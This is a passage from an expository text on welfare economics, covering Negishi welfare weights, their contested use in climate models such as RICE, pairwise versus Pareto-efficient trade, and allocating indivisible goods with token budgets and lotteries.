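For the flats, the marginal utility of wealth can be a range instead of a single number. At prices of 2, 1 and 0 tokens, a patient household gets 5 units of utility from its last token, which moves it from a flat in three years to a flat in one year. Another token would add only 2 units, by moving it to a flat now. An urgent household gets 4.5 units from its last token or from another one. So at these prices, the weight on a patient household can be anywhere from 4.5/5 = 0.9 to 4.5/2 = 2.25 times the weight on an urgent one. The planner's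 full range is 0.4 to 3.5, and other prices that support the same plan account for the rest of it.

### Searching over weights

Negishi (1960), in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, found another proof of Arrow and Debreu's 1954 existence result by searching over weights:

1. Choose some weights that add up to one.
2. Find the allocation that maximizes the weighted sum, along with its prices.
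3. For each person, compare the cost of their bundle with the value of their endowment. The difference is the transfer they would need.
4. If somebody's endowment is worth more than their bundle, raise their weight. If it is worth less, lower it.

Every set of positive weights gives a competitive equilibrium for *some* distribution of wealth. If reaching that distribution requires no transfers, the weights give an equilibrium for the endowments people started with.

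An example from Goeree (2022), in *The Economy's Potential Duality and Equilibrium*, shows the method at work. In a scaled-down version, there is one unit each of two goods, x and y. Person A has utility ⅔ ln x + ⅓ ln y, and person B has utility ⅓ ln x + ⅔ ln y. Let A's weight be a and B's 1 − a. For good x, the planner's condition is

$$\frac{2a}{3x_A} = p_x = \frac{1-a}{3x_B}.$$

So $x_A = 2a/(3p_x)$ and $x_B = (1-a)/(3p_x)$. These add up to one, which gives the price of x, and the same steps work for y:

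$$p_x = \frac{1+a}{3}, \quad p_y = \frac{2-a}{3}, \quad x_A = \frac{2a}{1+a}, \quad y_A = \frac{a}{2-a}.$$

A's bundle costs 2a/3 for the x and a/3 for the y, or a in total. The economy's goods are worth 1 in total, so A's weight equals A's share of the wealth. This agrees with the general formula, because someone with this kind of utility function and wealth w has a marginal utility of wealth of 1/w.

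Now suppose that A owns all of x and B owns all of y.

| A's weight | Prices of x and y | A's x and y | Cost of A's bundle | Value of A's endowment | Transfer to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.33, 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.89, 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

At a weight of 0.8, the planner gives A goods worth 0.20 more than A's endowment. We can correct this by subtracting 0.20 from the weight and trying again at 0.6. Repeating this gives 0.533 and then 0.511, and the distance from 0.5 shrinks by two thirds each time. We can also solve for the weight directly by setting the value of A's endowment, (1 + a)/3, equal to the value of A's allocation, a. This gives a = ½, and A then trades a third of the x for a third of the y.

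If A owns 80% of both goods instead, A's endowment is worth 0.8 at any prices, so a = 0.8. The last row of the table is then the equilibrium, and A needs no transfer.

### Why suitable weights exist

The two-person case shows why the search must succeed. When A's weight is close to zero, A's bundle is worth almost nothing, so it is worth less than A's endowment. When A's weight is close to one, B's bundle is worth less than B's endowment. If the bundles and prices change continuously with the weight, then at some weight in between, each person's bundle is worth exactly as much as their endowment.

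With more people, Negishi used a theorem that Shizuo Kakutani had proved in 1941. The adjustment in step 4 adds to each weight a small fraction of the person's surplus, which is the value of their endowment minus the cost of their bundle. It then replaces any negative result with zero and rescales the weights so that they add up to one. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that some set of weights is a *fixed point*, meaning that the adjustment leaves it unchanged. The theorem allows for cases where several allocations are equally good for the planner.

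At a fixed point nobody can have a zero weight. A person with zero weight gets nothing that has a price, so their surplus is the whole value of their endowment. Negishi assumed that everyone owns some of every good, which makes this value positive, so the rule would raise their weight above zero. Rescaling returns each weight to its previous value, so each person's surplus must be the same multiple of their weight. Since the weights are all positive, the surpluses are all positive, all negative or all zero. But they add up to zero, because the bundles together cost exactly what the endowments are worth. So each surplus is zero, and everyone can just afford their bundle.

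Repeated adjustments converged in the example, but the proof does not require them to. It also allows for more than one solution. Goeree constructs an economy with two people and two units of each good, in which each person starts with most of one good. Three sets of weights produce zero transfers, with the first person's weight at about 0.09, 0.5 or 0.91. In the middle equilibrium, that person ends up with one unit of each good. When their weight is 0.09, they end up with only about 0.2 units of one good and 0.5 of the other, because the good they have to sell is cheap. The same endowments are therefore consistent with all three equilibria in this economy, and specifying the weights picks out one of them.

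Searching over weights can also save a lot of computation. If three countries trade a thousand goods, an economist searching over prices has to find 999 relative prices. Negishi's method requires finding only two relative weights, although each attempt requires solving the planner's problem.

### What the weights mean

When A owned 80% of everything, A's weight was four times B's. That ratio depends on the scale we chose for utility. If we multiply all of A's utility numbers by ten, A's weight falls to a tenth of what it was, even though the market outcome is the same. So the ratio doesn't show that A is four times as important as B in the market.

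Other relabellings change the weights too. Suppose A's utility is $x^{2/3}y^{1/3}$ and B's is $x^{1/3}y^{2/3}$. These are the exponentials of the earlier functions and are still concave. Both people rank all bundles as before, so the efficient allocations, the equilibrium and its price ratio stay the same. But A's weight is now only about 1.14 times B's.

In general, replacing a utility function u with f(u), where f is increasing, multiplies the marginal utility of wealth by f′(u) and so divides the weight by f′(u). The efficient set does not change, since it depends only on which bundles each person prefers.

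Negishi's method starts from what people own and finds the weights that leave their wealth as it is, so the weights would be the same whether A had inherited 80% of everything or stolen it. A planner making an ethical judgment would instead first decide how much each person's utility should count, and then choose the allocation.

### Equal weights when money carries utility

Everyone has the same welfare weight when each person's utility is the amount of money they have plus the money value they place on everything else. Economists call this utility *transferable* because moving one unit of money from Ann to Bob lowers her utility by one and raises his by one. Everyone's marginal utility of wealth is then 1, and so is their weight. *Optimal Transport in Economics* (Fahli and Galichon, 2026) explains that payments between people cancel out when we add up the utilities, so a competitive equilibrium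 maximizes the unweighted sum of what everyone values or produces.

For example, suppose Ann and Bob are looking for jobs, and a bakery and a garage each need one worker. The table gives the value of what each pair of worker and business would produce in a day.

| | Bakery | Garage |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 7 |
| Bob | 8 | 3 |

The best total is 15, with Ann at the garage and Bob at the bakery, even though Ann would produce more than Bob at either place. Wages of 5 for Ann and 3 for Bob can support this assignment, leaving 2 for the garage owner and 5 for the bakery owner. Ann and the bakery owner could produce 10 together, but they already get 10 between them. Bob and the garage owner could produce 3, and they already get 5. So no worker and owner can both gain by leaving their current partners. This also proves that 15 is the maximum, because no pair can produce more than its two members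 already earn, and all four earn 15 in total.

Unequal weights would not work here. If Ann's weight were 2 and everyone else's were 1, each coin the planner moved from Bob to Ann would raise the sum by one. If people could go into debt without limit, the sum would have no maximum.

Fahli and Galichon restrict the conclusion to economies with transferable utility. Transferable utility requires that people can pay what they owe and that an extra dollar is worth as much to a poor person as to a rich one. Equal weights in this setting do not mean equal concern for everyone's wellbeing. If a rich buyer would pay 10 for a train seat and a poor one would pay 5, the equally weighted sum is higher when the rich buyer gets it, even if the poor one needs it more.

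### The dispute over weights in climate models

The meaning of the weights became a practical question when economists began using Negishi's method in climate policy. *Integrated assessment models* are computer models that link economic growth to emissions, warming and the damage from warming. Some divide the world into regions and compute the policy that maximizes the sum of the regions' utilities over several centuries. One of the best known is RICE, which William Nordhaus and Zili Yang introduced in 1996.

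These models usually assume that everyone has the same utility function and that another dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. With equal weights, the solution would be to move income from rich regions to poor ones until incomes were equal, whatever happened to the climate. Stanton (2010), in *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models*, describes how modellers prevent this. They first run the model without transfers between regions and calculate each region's marginal utility of consumption in each period. Then they set each weight to one divided by the corresponding marginal utility and run the model again. Another dollar now adds the same amount to the weighted sum wherever it goes, so moving money between regions no longer increases the total.

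Stanton objects that these weights count the welfare of people in rich regions more than that of people in poor ones, and that most users of the results do not know this. She also finds the practice inconsistent, because a dollar counts for less if it goes to a richer future generation but not if it goes to a richer region today. Counting future dollars for less is a reason to delay expensive cuts in emissions. She suggests several remedies, including publishing results with and without the weights, and maximizing money instead of utility so that dollars count equally across regions and generations.

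Her objection about rich and poor is consistent with the point that weights depend on the scale of utility. Modellers who give everyone the same utility function, and use it to compare generations, have already chosen a common scale, and on that scale the weights favour the rich.

Modellers have defended the weights on practical grounds. Yang and Nordhaus argued that without the weights, their model produced unrealistic flows of capital to poor regions. Klaus Keller and colleagues accepted that such flows would greatly improve welfare, but wrote that climate change would then be "drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment". Alan Manne, who helped build another of the models, described the weights as each region's dollar voting rights over the world's resources. Nordhaus has written that he uses maximization to simulate competitive markets, and that if the distribution of endowments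 is unacceptable, the exercise is "purely algorithmic and has no compelling normative properties".

This last defence is a fair account of what Negishi proved, but it also limits what modellers can claim. A simulation of a market with efficient climate policy does not show which policy governments ought to choose, and calling its carbon price "optimal" can lead people to think it does.

In *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, Lang (2026) measures how much difference the weights make. He keeps the ban on transfers between regions but treats it as a constraint on the planner, so it doesn't have to be built into the weights. In a 12-region version of RICE, he compares Negishi weights with equal weights for everyone alive at the same time. He solves the equal-weight problem twice, once with a single world carbon price and once with a separate price for each region. The table shows his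 results with future utility discounted by 1.5% a year.

| | Negishi weights | Equal weights, one price | Equal weights, regional prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon price in 2025, per ton of CO₂ | $25 | $29 | $5 (Africa) to $338 (US) |
| Total industrial emissions, compared with Negishi weights | – | 5% lower | 21% lower |
| Peak warming | 3.00°C | 2.93°C | 2.60°C |

In 2025, the Negishi weight on Africa is about 1/70 of the weight on the United States, which under Lang's utility function corresponds to about 1/17 of the consumption per person. Africa also accounts for most of the difference between the two uniform prices, because in RICE it has the greatest damage from warming relative to its economy and the fastest-growing population. When Lang removes Africa from the equal-weight sum, peak warming returns to 3.00°C.

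Equal weights do not always lead to stricter policy. Lang proves for two regions that they raise a uniform carbon price only if the poor region would choose a higher price than the rich one. In RICE, Africa would choose a world price of $64 and the United States $30, but Russia would choose only $7. Under some simplifying assumptions, Negishi weights produce an average of the regions' preferred prices weighted by wealth, while equal weights produce roughly an average weighted by population. Manne's comparison with dollar voting is therefore quite accurate.

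A defender of Negishi weights could argue that a uniform price cuts emissions at the lowest monetary cost, and that governments can address inequality separately through transfers. Lang answers that large transfers are not available, and that even with them, the efficient amount of abatement would depend on the transfers, because richer people are willing to pay more to avoid warming. Without transfers, his regional prices are also Pareto efficient. They cut emissions with the smallest loss of utility, since a dollar spent in the United States causes less hardship than a dollar spent in Africa. Rich regions would still be worse off over the whole period than under a uniform price. Strict rules in some countries can also push emissions into others unless governments add border charges or binding limits.

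For a uniform price, the weights matter much less than the discount rate. When Lang lowers the rate from 1.5% to 0.1%, the price with Negishi weights rises from $25 to $100 and peak warming falls to 1.84°C, whereas switching to equal weights at the original rate adds only $4 to the price. Regional prices make a larger difference, lowering peak warming by 0.4°C at the higher discount rate. These figures come from one model, and others might give different results.

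*On Differentiated Carbon Prices and Discount Rates* (Anthoff, Dennig and Emmerling, 2021) raises a different problem that does not depend on any view about inequality. Negishi gave each person a single weight, but RICE and several similar models give each region a new weight in every period. These changing weights alter how the region trades off the present against the future.

For example, suppose that people in two regions discount future utility by 1.5% a year and have logarithmic utility, and that consumption grows by 3% a year in one region and 1% in the other. Each region's discount rate for money is roughly 1.5% plus its growth rate, or 4.5% and 2.5%. With perfect capital markets, lending between the regions would equalize these rates, but in real markets such differences persist. The changing weights hide the difference by making the planner use one rate for both regions, say 3.5%.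 This amounts to discounting future utility by 0.5% in the fast-growing region and 2.5% in the slow-growing one, although people in both regions discount it by 1.5%.

The resulting policy is inefficient. If a uniform carbon price rises by 3.5% a year, the fast-growing region could emit one more ton this year and one less next year. It would save the price of a ton now and pay 3.5% more a year later. At its own discount rate of 4.5%, the later payment is worth about 1% less than the saving, so the region gains. In Anthoff and colleagues' model, only total emissions over time matter, so nobody else loses. When the regions' discount rates differ, efficient carbon prices must grow at different rates, so they cannot be equal everywhere in every year.

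## 1968 to 1982: When trade between pairs is enough, and when it is not

A planner looking for welfare weights considers everybody at once, and a single set of market-clearing prices balances everybody's trades at once. People who barter usually trade with one other person at a time. They may reach a point where no two of them can both gain by trading, even though the group as a whole could still gain.

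Suppose there are three types with one person in each. The table shows how much each person values a full crate of each good. A fraction of a crate is worth the same fraction of that value.

| | Holds one crate of | Apples (a) | Beans (b) | Coffee (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | apples | 1 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Person 2 | beans | 0.1 | 1 | 2 |
| Person 3 | coffee | 2 | 0.1 | 1 |

Person 1 would trade up to two crates of apples for a crate of beans, but person 2 has little use for apples and would ask for ten. The other two pairs can't agree on a trade either, because one person wants what the other has but can offer almost nothing the other values. But if person 1 gives the apples to person 3, person 3 gives the coffee to person 2, and person 2 gives the beans to person 1, everyone's utility doubles from 1 to 2.

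Goldman and Starr (1982), in *Pairwise, t-Wise, and Pareto Optimalities*, call an allocation *pairwise optimal* if no two people can trade with each other so that one gains and the other does not lose. It is *t-wise optimal* if no group of t people can trade among themselves so that at least one gains and none loses. When t equals the size of the whole population, this is Pareto efficiency. The allocation in the table is pairwise optimal but not 3-wise optimal.

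No single set of prices would lead all three people to keep what they have. For person 1 to keep the apples and person 2 the beans, beans must cost between 2 and 10 times as much as apples. For the same reason, coffee must cost between 2 and 10 times as much as beans, and apples between 2 and 10 times as much as coffee. Each pair has prices at which neither person wants to trade, but together the three conditions would require apples to cost at least eight times their own price.

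### The cycle test

The same reasoning leads to a test for any number of people with linear utilities. Let $v_i(g)$ be the value of a unit of good g to person i, and let $\lambda_i$ be that person's welfare weight. An allocation maximizes the weighted sum of utilities exactly when every unit of every good is in the hands of someone for whom its weighted value is highest. So if person i holds some of good g, then $\lambda_i v_i(g) \ge \lambda_j v_j(g)$ for every other person j. Dividing gives an upper limit on j's weight relative to i's. If i holds several goods, the lowest of these limits is the one that matters:

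$$\frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_i} \le r_{ij}, \qquad r_{ij} = \min_{g \text{ held by } i} \frac{v_i(g)}{v_j(g)}.$$

The number $r_{ij}$ is also the utility that i loses for each unit of utility that j gains when i gives j the good that makes this loss smallest. In the example, $r_{13}$, $r_{32}$ and $r_{21}$ are ½, because each transfer gives a good to the person who likes it best. The other three ratios are 10. The limits require person 1's weight to be at least twice person 3's, person 3's to be at least twice person 2's, and person 2's to be at least twice person 1's, so no positive weights satisfy them.

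Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi (2019), in *Efficient Fair Division with Minimal Sharing*, prove that an allocation is efficient exactly when the product of these ratios around every cycle of people is at least 1, and that this is also exactly when suitable weights exist. The proof is short if everyone holds something and places a positive value on every good.

1. *If weights exist, every product is at least 1.* Take the cycle from person 1 to 3 to 2 and back to 1. Multiplying the three limits together gives

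$$1 = \frac{\lambda_3}{\lambda_1}\cdot\frac{\lambda_2}{\lambda_3}\cdot\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_2} \le r_{13}\,r_{32}\,r_{21}.$$

   The weights cancel in the same way around any other cycle.

2. *If some product is below 1, everyone in that cycle can gain.* Let one person give up goods worth a small amount ε to them. The next person gains ε divided by the ratio between them, and passes on goods worth slightly less than that gain. Everyone else does the same. When the goods come back round, the person who started receives nearly ε divided by the whole product, which is more than ε.

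3. *If no product is below 1, weights exist.* Give person 1 a weight of 1. For anyone else, multiply the ratios along each route from person 1 to that person, and use the smallest result as the weight. A smallest result exists because going round a cycle never makes the product smaller. One way to reach j is to take the best route to i and then step from i to j, which gives $\lambda_i r_{ij}$. Since $\lambda_j$ is the smallest product over all routes, $\lambda_j \le \lambda_i r_{ij}$, as required.

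4. *If positive weights exist, the allocation is efficient.* The earlier proof for maxima with positive weights applies here unchanged.

A cycle of two people is a bilateral trade. In the example, each pair's product is 10 × ½ = 5, so no pair can gain. The three-person product is ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8, so the three can gain by trading in a cycle. If person 1 gives person 3 a tenth of a crate of apples, person 3 gains 0.2 and can give person 2 0.2 crates of coffee. Person 2 then gains 0.4 and can give person 1 0.4 crates of beans. Those beans are worth 0.8 to person 1, eight times as much as the apples, and the other two break even.

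The test also detects trades that are not one for one. Suppose person 1 valued a crate of beans at only 0.6. Swapping whole crates would now leave person 1 worse off, but the three-person product is about 0.42, so some rotation still helps everyone. If person 1 gives up half the apples, person 3 gives up 0.8 crates of coffee and person 2 gives up all the beans, their utilities rise from 1 each to 1.1 for person 1, 1.6 for person 2 and 1.2 for person 3.

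Once we have weights, we can read off prices as

$$p(g) = \max_i \lambda_i v_i(g).$$

Each good that person i holds gives them $1/\lambda_i$ units of utility per unit of money, as in Negishi's formula, and no other good gives them more. So if person i's wealth equals the cost of their bundle, that bundle is the best they can afford.

After the rotation, equal weights satisfy all the limits, and every crate has a price of 2. At these prices, each person can sell the crate they started with and buy the one they like best, so a market would carry out the rotation without anyone arranging a three-way deal. The route method in step 3 gives weights of 1, 2 and 4, and its prices of 8 for apples, 2 for beans and 4 for coffee support the same allocation. These prices would need transfers, because person 1 would start with apples worth 8 and end up with beans worth 2.

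Checking every possible group would be slow, because two hundred people form 19,900 pairs and more than 1.3 million groups of three. Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi replace the ratios with their logarithms, so that a product below 1 becomes a negative sum, and use a standard algorithm for finding negative cycles in a network. With n people and m goods, the running time grows no faster than nm(n + m). Pairwise checks can still narrow the search for efficient allocations, even when they cannot prove that an allocation is efficient. Brânzei and Sandomirskiy (2019), in *Algorithms for Competitive Division of Chores*, recover the efficient allocations of chores among many people by combining the solutions for each pair.

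When utility functions are curved, the test uses marginal utilities at the current allocation in place of the values v. If utilities are concave, an allocation that passes the test is efficient. As Goldman and Starr point out, the converse holds only if the efficient allocation has prices that make it a competitive equilibrium, and Arrow's exceptional case has no such prices.

The test also assumes that people can trade fractions of goods, or probabilities of receiving them. Beynier, Bouveret and colleagues (2019), in *Efficiency, Sequenceability and Deal-Optimality in Fair Division of Indivisible Goods*, study cycles in which each person passes on one whole object. They show that no such cycle can improve an allocation if and only if people could have reached it by taking turns to pick their favourite remaining object. This condition is weaker than efficiency. In one of their examples, one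 person values three objects at 5, 4 and 2, and another values them at 8, 2 and 1. If the first person has the first object and the second person has the other two, their utilities are 5 and 3. Any one-for-one exchange makes the first person worse off, but swapping the whole bundles raises the utilities to 6 and 8.

### When holdings overlap

In the example with the crates, no two people hold the same good. Sharing a good makes a difference because it fixes the ratio of two people's weights. If i and j both hold some of good g, then $r_{ij}$ is at most $v_i(g)/v_j(g)$ and $r_{ji}$ is at most $v_j(g)/v_i(g)$, so their product is at most 1. If the two have no profitable trade left, the product is also at least 1, and therefore

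$$r_{ij} = \frac{v_i(g)}{v_j(g)}.$$

Now suppose everyone holds some of the same good, m, and values it. In a pairwise optimal allocation, the product around a cycle of three people is

$$\frac{v_1(m)}{v_2(m)}\cdot\frac{v_2(m)}{v_3(m)}\cdot\frac{v_3(m)}{v_1(m)} = 1,$$

and longer cycles cancel in the same way. No cycle has a product below 1, so the allocation is efficient. This is a result of Feldman (1973), in *Bilateral trading processes, pairwise optimality, and Pareto optimality*. It is enough for one person to want the good, because anyone who held some without wanting it could give it to that person, and the allocation would not be pairwise optimal.

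Such a good works like money. If the three people also have some money and value each unit of it at 1, person 1 can buy the beans from person 2 for 1.5. Person 2 can buy the coffee from person 3 for the same price, and person 3 can buy the apples from person 1. Buyer and seller each gain 0.5 from every sale, and each person ends up with as much money as they started with. But the condition applies to what people hold when trading stops, so the theorem no longer guarantees efficiency if some of them have run out of money by then.

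A person who holds some of every good can have the same effect, as Trout Rader, an economist at Washington University in St. Louis, proved in 1968. Suppose a shopkeeper has a crate of each good and values them all equally. The shopkeeper can trade 0.9 crates of beans for person 1's crate of apples, then 0.9 crates of coffee for person 2's crate of beans, and then 0.9 crates of apples for person 3's crate of coffee. Each customer's utility rises from 1 to 1.8, and the shopkeeper ends up with 1.1 crates of each good.

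In general, the shopkeeper's marginal utilities work as prices. Anyone who would gain by exchanging one good for another at these prices could do so with the shopkeeper, who has both goods. If no such trade remains, everyone already has the best bundle they can afford at these prices.

In a table of holdings with a row for each person and a column for each good, Rader's condition requires a row without zeros, and Feldman's requires a column without zeros. Goldman and Starr prove that swapping the roles of people and goods never changes whether t-wise optimality guarantees efficiency, so each theorem follows from the other.

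Even when every pair shares a good, trade between pairs may not reach a Pareto-efficient allocation. In Goldman and Starr's example, person 1 holds one unit each of apples and beans, person 2 beans and coffee, and person 3 apples and coffee. Person 1 values apples at 2 and beans at 1, person 2 values beans at 2 and coffee at 1, and person 3 values coffee at 2 and apples at 1. Each values the missing good at 0. Since persons 1 and 2 both hold beans, person 2's welfare weight must be half of person 1's. Similarly, person 3's weight must be half of person 2's because both hold coffee, and person 1's must be half of person 3's because both hold apples. No positive weights satisfy all three conditions. If person 1 gives beans to person 2, person 2 gives coffee to person 3, and person 3 gives apples to person 1, each person's utility rises from 3 to 4.

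The example needs the zeros in people's holdings, but it would still work if the zeros in their values were small positive numbers. Goldman and Starr consider zero holdings normal, since most people consume none of most goods, especially if goods with different dates, locations or qualities count as different goods. The housing office's flats, for instance, are different goods only because they become available at different times.

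In 1976, Rader found a more general condition by adding people one at a time and checking that each newcomer's exchange rates already follow from other people's. He assumed that nobody wants a good they do not hold. Goldman and Starr dropped this assumption by also requiring the existing holdings to link the newcomer's goods to the goods the newcomer does not hold. They also allowed for adding goods one at a time.

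Suppose we add tea to the apples, beans and coffee, and four people each lack a different good but hold some of each of the other three. Nobody holds all four goods, and no good is held by everyone. But each pair of people now shares two goods, so at a pairwise optimal allocation they must agree on the exchange rate between those goods. The person without tea has rates between apples, beans and coffee. The person without apples has the same rate between beans and coffee, and adds a rate for tea. The other two people each share a pair of goods with both of them, so their rates must match too. Pairwise optimality therefore implies efficiency here.

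### How large a group to check

Trade in larger groups may be enough when trade between pairs is not. Goldman and Starr prove that t-wise optimality implies efficiency if all but t − 2 people hold some particular good, or if one person holds all but t − 2 of the goods. For example, suppose everyone except one person has money, and no group of three can gain. Any rotation among four people includes at least three who have money, so two of them are on opposite sides of the circle. These two can pay each other, which splits the rotation into two rotations of three people. The products for the two smaller rotations multiply to give the product for the larger one, so if the rotation of four were profitable, at least one of the rotations of three would be too.

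We also never need to check groups larger than the number of goods, as other economists had shown in the 1970s. If two people in a rotation pass on the same good, they can swap recipients. This again splits the rotation into two smaller ones, at least one of which is profitable if the original was. We can repeat this step until we reach a profitable rotation in which no two people pass on the same good. So pairs are always enough when there are only two goods, as in Edgeworth's analysis, and groups of three are enough when there are three goods, even with a million people.

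Goldman and Starr also prove that if t-wise optimality does not guarantee efficiency for some pattern of holdings, there are preferences for which no group of t can gain but a group of t + 1 can. Pairwise optimality therefore guarantees efficiency for a pattern if, whatever the preferences, no group of three can gain when no pair can. For particular preferences, however, the smallest group that can gain may be much larger than three.

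Goldman and Starr did not find a condition on holdings that is both necessary and sufficient. Their necessary condition is that if any one person leaves, the remaining people's holdings still link that person's goods. This is not sufficient, because two copies of the three-person example satisfy it, since everyone has a double, and the three-way rotation is still beneficial. Goldman and Starr focused on holdings because an observer can see them, unlike preferences. In 2021 Ortoleva and colleagues restricted preferences instead, and showed that pairwise checks suffice when types can be ordered by risk aversion.

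### Whether repeated trade gets there

These theorems apply once trade between pairs has stopped, but they do not show that it will stop. *Decentralized Convergence to Equilibrium Prices in Trading Networks* (2024) notes that prices in over-the-counter financial markets come from uncoordinated negotiations between pairs. Feldman modelled a process in which two people trade until they have no joint gains left, and then another pair does the same. He showed that the allocations the process keeps approaching are efficient if one good is sufficiently like money.

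In *Decentralized Exchange, Out-of-Equilibrium Dynamics and Convergence to Efficiency*, Ghosal and Porter (2010) assume that people calculate much less. Two people meet at random, one proposes a random trade, and the other accepts if it is an improvement. Utilities never fall, and the fixed supply of goods limits how high they can rise. Every pair keeps meeting, so if two people had a mutually beneficial trade available, they would eventually find one. Trade therefore converges to pairwise optimal allocations. The proof requires that the chance of proposing a useful trade does not fall towards zero. If that chance halves in every period, there is a positive probability that nobody ever proposes one.

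Their process can also stall at the start. They adapt an example that Herbert Scarf published in 1959, in which each of three people needs equal amounts of two goods. Person 1 holds a unit of apples and needs apples and beans. Person 2 holds beans and needs beans and coffee, and person 3 holds coffee and needs coffee and apples. All three start with a utility of zero. If everyone passed half of their good to the person who needs it, each would have a utility of ½, but no trade between two people benefits both. Beans are no use to person 2 without coffee, so person 2 could give half of them to person 1 without loss, but has no reason to.

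Ghosal and Porter's remedy is to let people sometimes accept small losses, either by mistake or as an experiment. In their model, trade then starts and converges to an efficient allocation, as long as the losses add up to a finite amount. The result depends on people accepting trades that a cautious trader would turn down.

In *Rethinking Arrow–Debreu* (2025), people instead propose transactions to each other, and a rotation consists of matching proposals between neighbours. If a profitable cycle exists, so does an equilibrium in which everyone in the cycle sells to one neighbour and buys from the other. The person who wants to trade the least sets the amount for everyone. The result shows that such proposals can last once made, but people still have to find them.

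Money makes it easier to find a rotation. Ostroy and Starr explained in 1974 that without money, people need a great deal of information about who trades with whom, when, and what they want. If everyone holds a medium of exchange, each person only needs to know that others will accept it. In *Direct Exchange in Linear Economies*, Flåm and Gramstad (2012) prove that repeated bilateral trade with side payments reaches a competitive equilibrium in linear economies under weak assumptions. In their example, another three-person rotation takes three separate deals. In each deal, one person gains 3 and pays 2.5 to the other, who loses 2.

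Deride, Jofré and Rockafellar (2023), in *Reaching an Equilibrium of Prices and Holdings of Goods*, allow only deals in which one person buys one good from another for money. Each person has a threshold price for each good, equal to its marginal utility divided by that of money, and sells above this price and buys below it. If no such deal is left, the holdings are a competitive equilibrium, and the price of each good is the highest threshold anyone has for it. This condition rules out fewer deals than the one in Feldman's theorem, which requires that no pair can gain from trading bundles of goods.

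They also prove that this kind of trading converges if everyone always keeps some of every good. People trade only if the price beats their threshold by some margin, and when no more trades are possible, they lower the margin. Each trade raises both people's utility by at least a fixed multiple of the square of their margins, so only finitely many trades can take place before the margin is lowered again. Without the assumption that everyone keeps some of every good, their simulations sometimes got stuck.

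In a simulation with five people and nine goods besides money, all 50 runs reached an equilibrium, but the final prices depended on the random order in which people met. For example, one good cost 1.386 in one run and 1.391 in another. It would have cost 1.450 if everyone had traded at once at market-clearing prices.

The differences can be far larger when people start with very unequal holdings. In another simulation, person 1 began with most of the money and about a tenth of each of the other two goods. Persons 2 and 3 each held most of the good the other wanted, but had little money. Person 1 ended up with over 70% of both goods, compared with about 7% in the market-clearing equilibrium. Deride and colleagues see this as a reason to doubt that market-clearing prices describe real markets. The result also shows how much requiring money in every deal can favour whoever has the money. Both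 outcomes are efficient, and everyone gained from each deal they made. But the final prices in the simulation fit the holdings people ended up with, which were worth very different amounts from those they started with.

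## 1979 onward: Indivisible goods, lotteries and budgets of tokens

Exchange is easiest to analyse when people can split every good. But a flat or a school place has to go whole to one household or child. An efficient allocation of such goods may not maximise total welfare under any set of welfare weights, or there may be no prices that support it as a competitive equilibrium. Suppose Alice values two items at 3 and 2, and George values them at 4 and 1. There are four ways to divide the items between them without splitting either.

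| Alice gets | George gets | Alice's utility | George's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Neither | 5 | 0 |
| First | Second | 3 | 1 |
| Second | First | 2 | 4 |
| Neither | Both | 0 | 5 |

All four are efficient among whole-item allocations, because each step down the table lowers Alice's utility and raises George's. But a planner would not choose the second row under any positive weights. Alice's utility is 2 lower and George's is 1 higher in the second row than in the first, so George's weight would have to be at least twice Alice's. Alice's utility is 1 higher and George's is 3 lower in the second row than in the third, so Alice's weight would also have to be at least three times George's.

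If they could split the items, Alice could trade half of the first item for all of the second, and their utilities would rise from 3 and 1 to 3.5 and 2. They can get the same expected utilities without splitting either item if Alice takes the second and they toss a coin for the first.

### Prices for whole items

The second row has prices but no weights. Let the first item cost 7 tokens and the second 3, and give Alice 7 tokens and George 3. Alice can afford either item but not both, so she buys the first, and George can afford only the second. This equilibrium depends on the items being indivisible. If Alice could buy fractions, she would buy the second item and four sevenths of the first.

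Each price is the sum of what the two people think the item is worth. Babaioff, Nisan and Talgam-Cohen (2017), in *Competitive Equilibrium with Indivisible Goods and Generic Budgets*, prove that such prices support every efficient allocation between two people with additive values, meaning that a bundle is worth the sum of its items. Suppose George could afford to replace some of his items with some of Alice's, and would gain. Alice's items cost no more than his but are worth more to him. Since the price is the sum of the two values, they must be worth less to her. So Alice would gain from the exchange too, and the allocation was not efficient. (If one person gets everything, it is enough to leave the other too poor to buy anything.)

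The argument works because whatever George gives up goes to Alice, and because values add up in the same way as prices. Babaioff and colleagues note that the theorem fails for general preferences, even with two people. For example, suppose there are two tickets for a Friday concert and two for a Saturday concert. Alice will only go with a friend. She values two Saturday tickets at 3 and two Friday tickets at 2. George goes alone. He values one Saturday ticket at 2, one Friday ticket at 1 and one of each at 3.

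If Alice has the two Friday tickets and George the two Saturday ones, each has a utility of 2. This is efficient, because George could gain only by going on both nights, which would leave Alice without a pair, and Alice could gain only by taking both Saturday tickets. But George would like to swap one of his tickets for a Friday one, so each Friday ticket has to cost more than each Saturday ticket. Alice would then buy the two Saturday tickets instead, because they cost less than her Friday ones. So no prices support this allocation, although a planner would choose it for any weight on Alice between half of George's weight and his full weight. When goods are indivisible, an allocation can therefore have supporting prices but no weights, as with Alice and George's two items, or weights but no prices, as with the tickets.

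When items are indivisible, an equilibrium may also not exist if people have equal budgets. If two people with one token each want the same item, both will try to buy it at any price up to one token, and neither can afford it at a higher price. Babaioff and colleagues show that, for two people with additive values, an equilibrium exists if the budgets are nearly but not exactly equal. With a single item, the person with the slightly larger budget gets it.

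### Selling chances instead of goods

If the price of the item were two tokens, each person could instead buy half a chance of getting it. In *The Efficient Allocation of Individuals to Positions*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) developed this idea into a general procedure. Part of their motivation was the assignment of Harvard students to residence halls. In 1977 the college began filling places with first choices before considering second choices, and administrators believed many students responded by not listing their real favourite. Charging higher rent for more popular halls was not an option, just as few universities would let rich professors pay to avoid committee work.

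Their procedure has five steps:

1. Each person gets a budget of tokens and reports a utility for each good.
2. The office sets a price for each good. A 40% chance of a good costs 40% of its price.
3. For each person, the office finds the best lottery that the budget can buy, with chances that add up to 100%.
4. It adjusts the prices until the expected demand for each good equals the supply.
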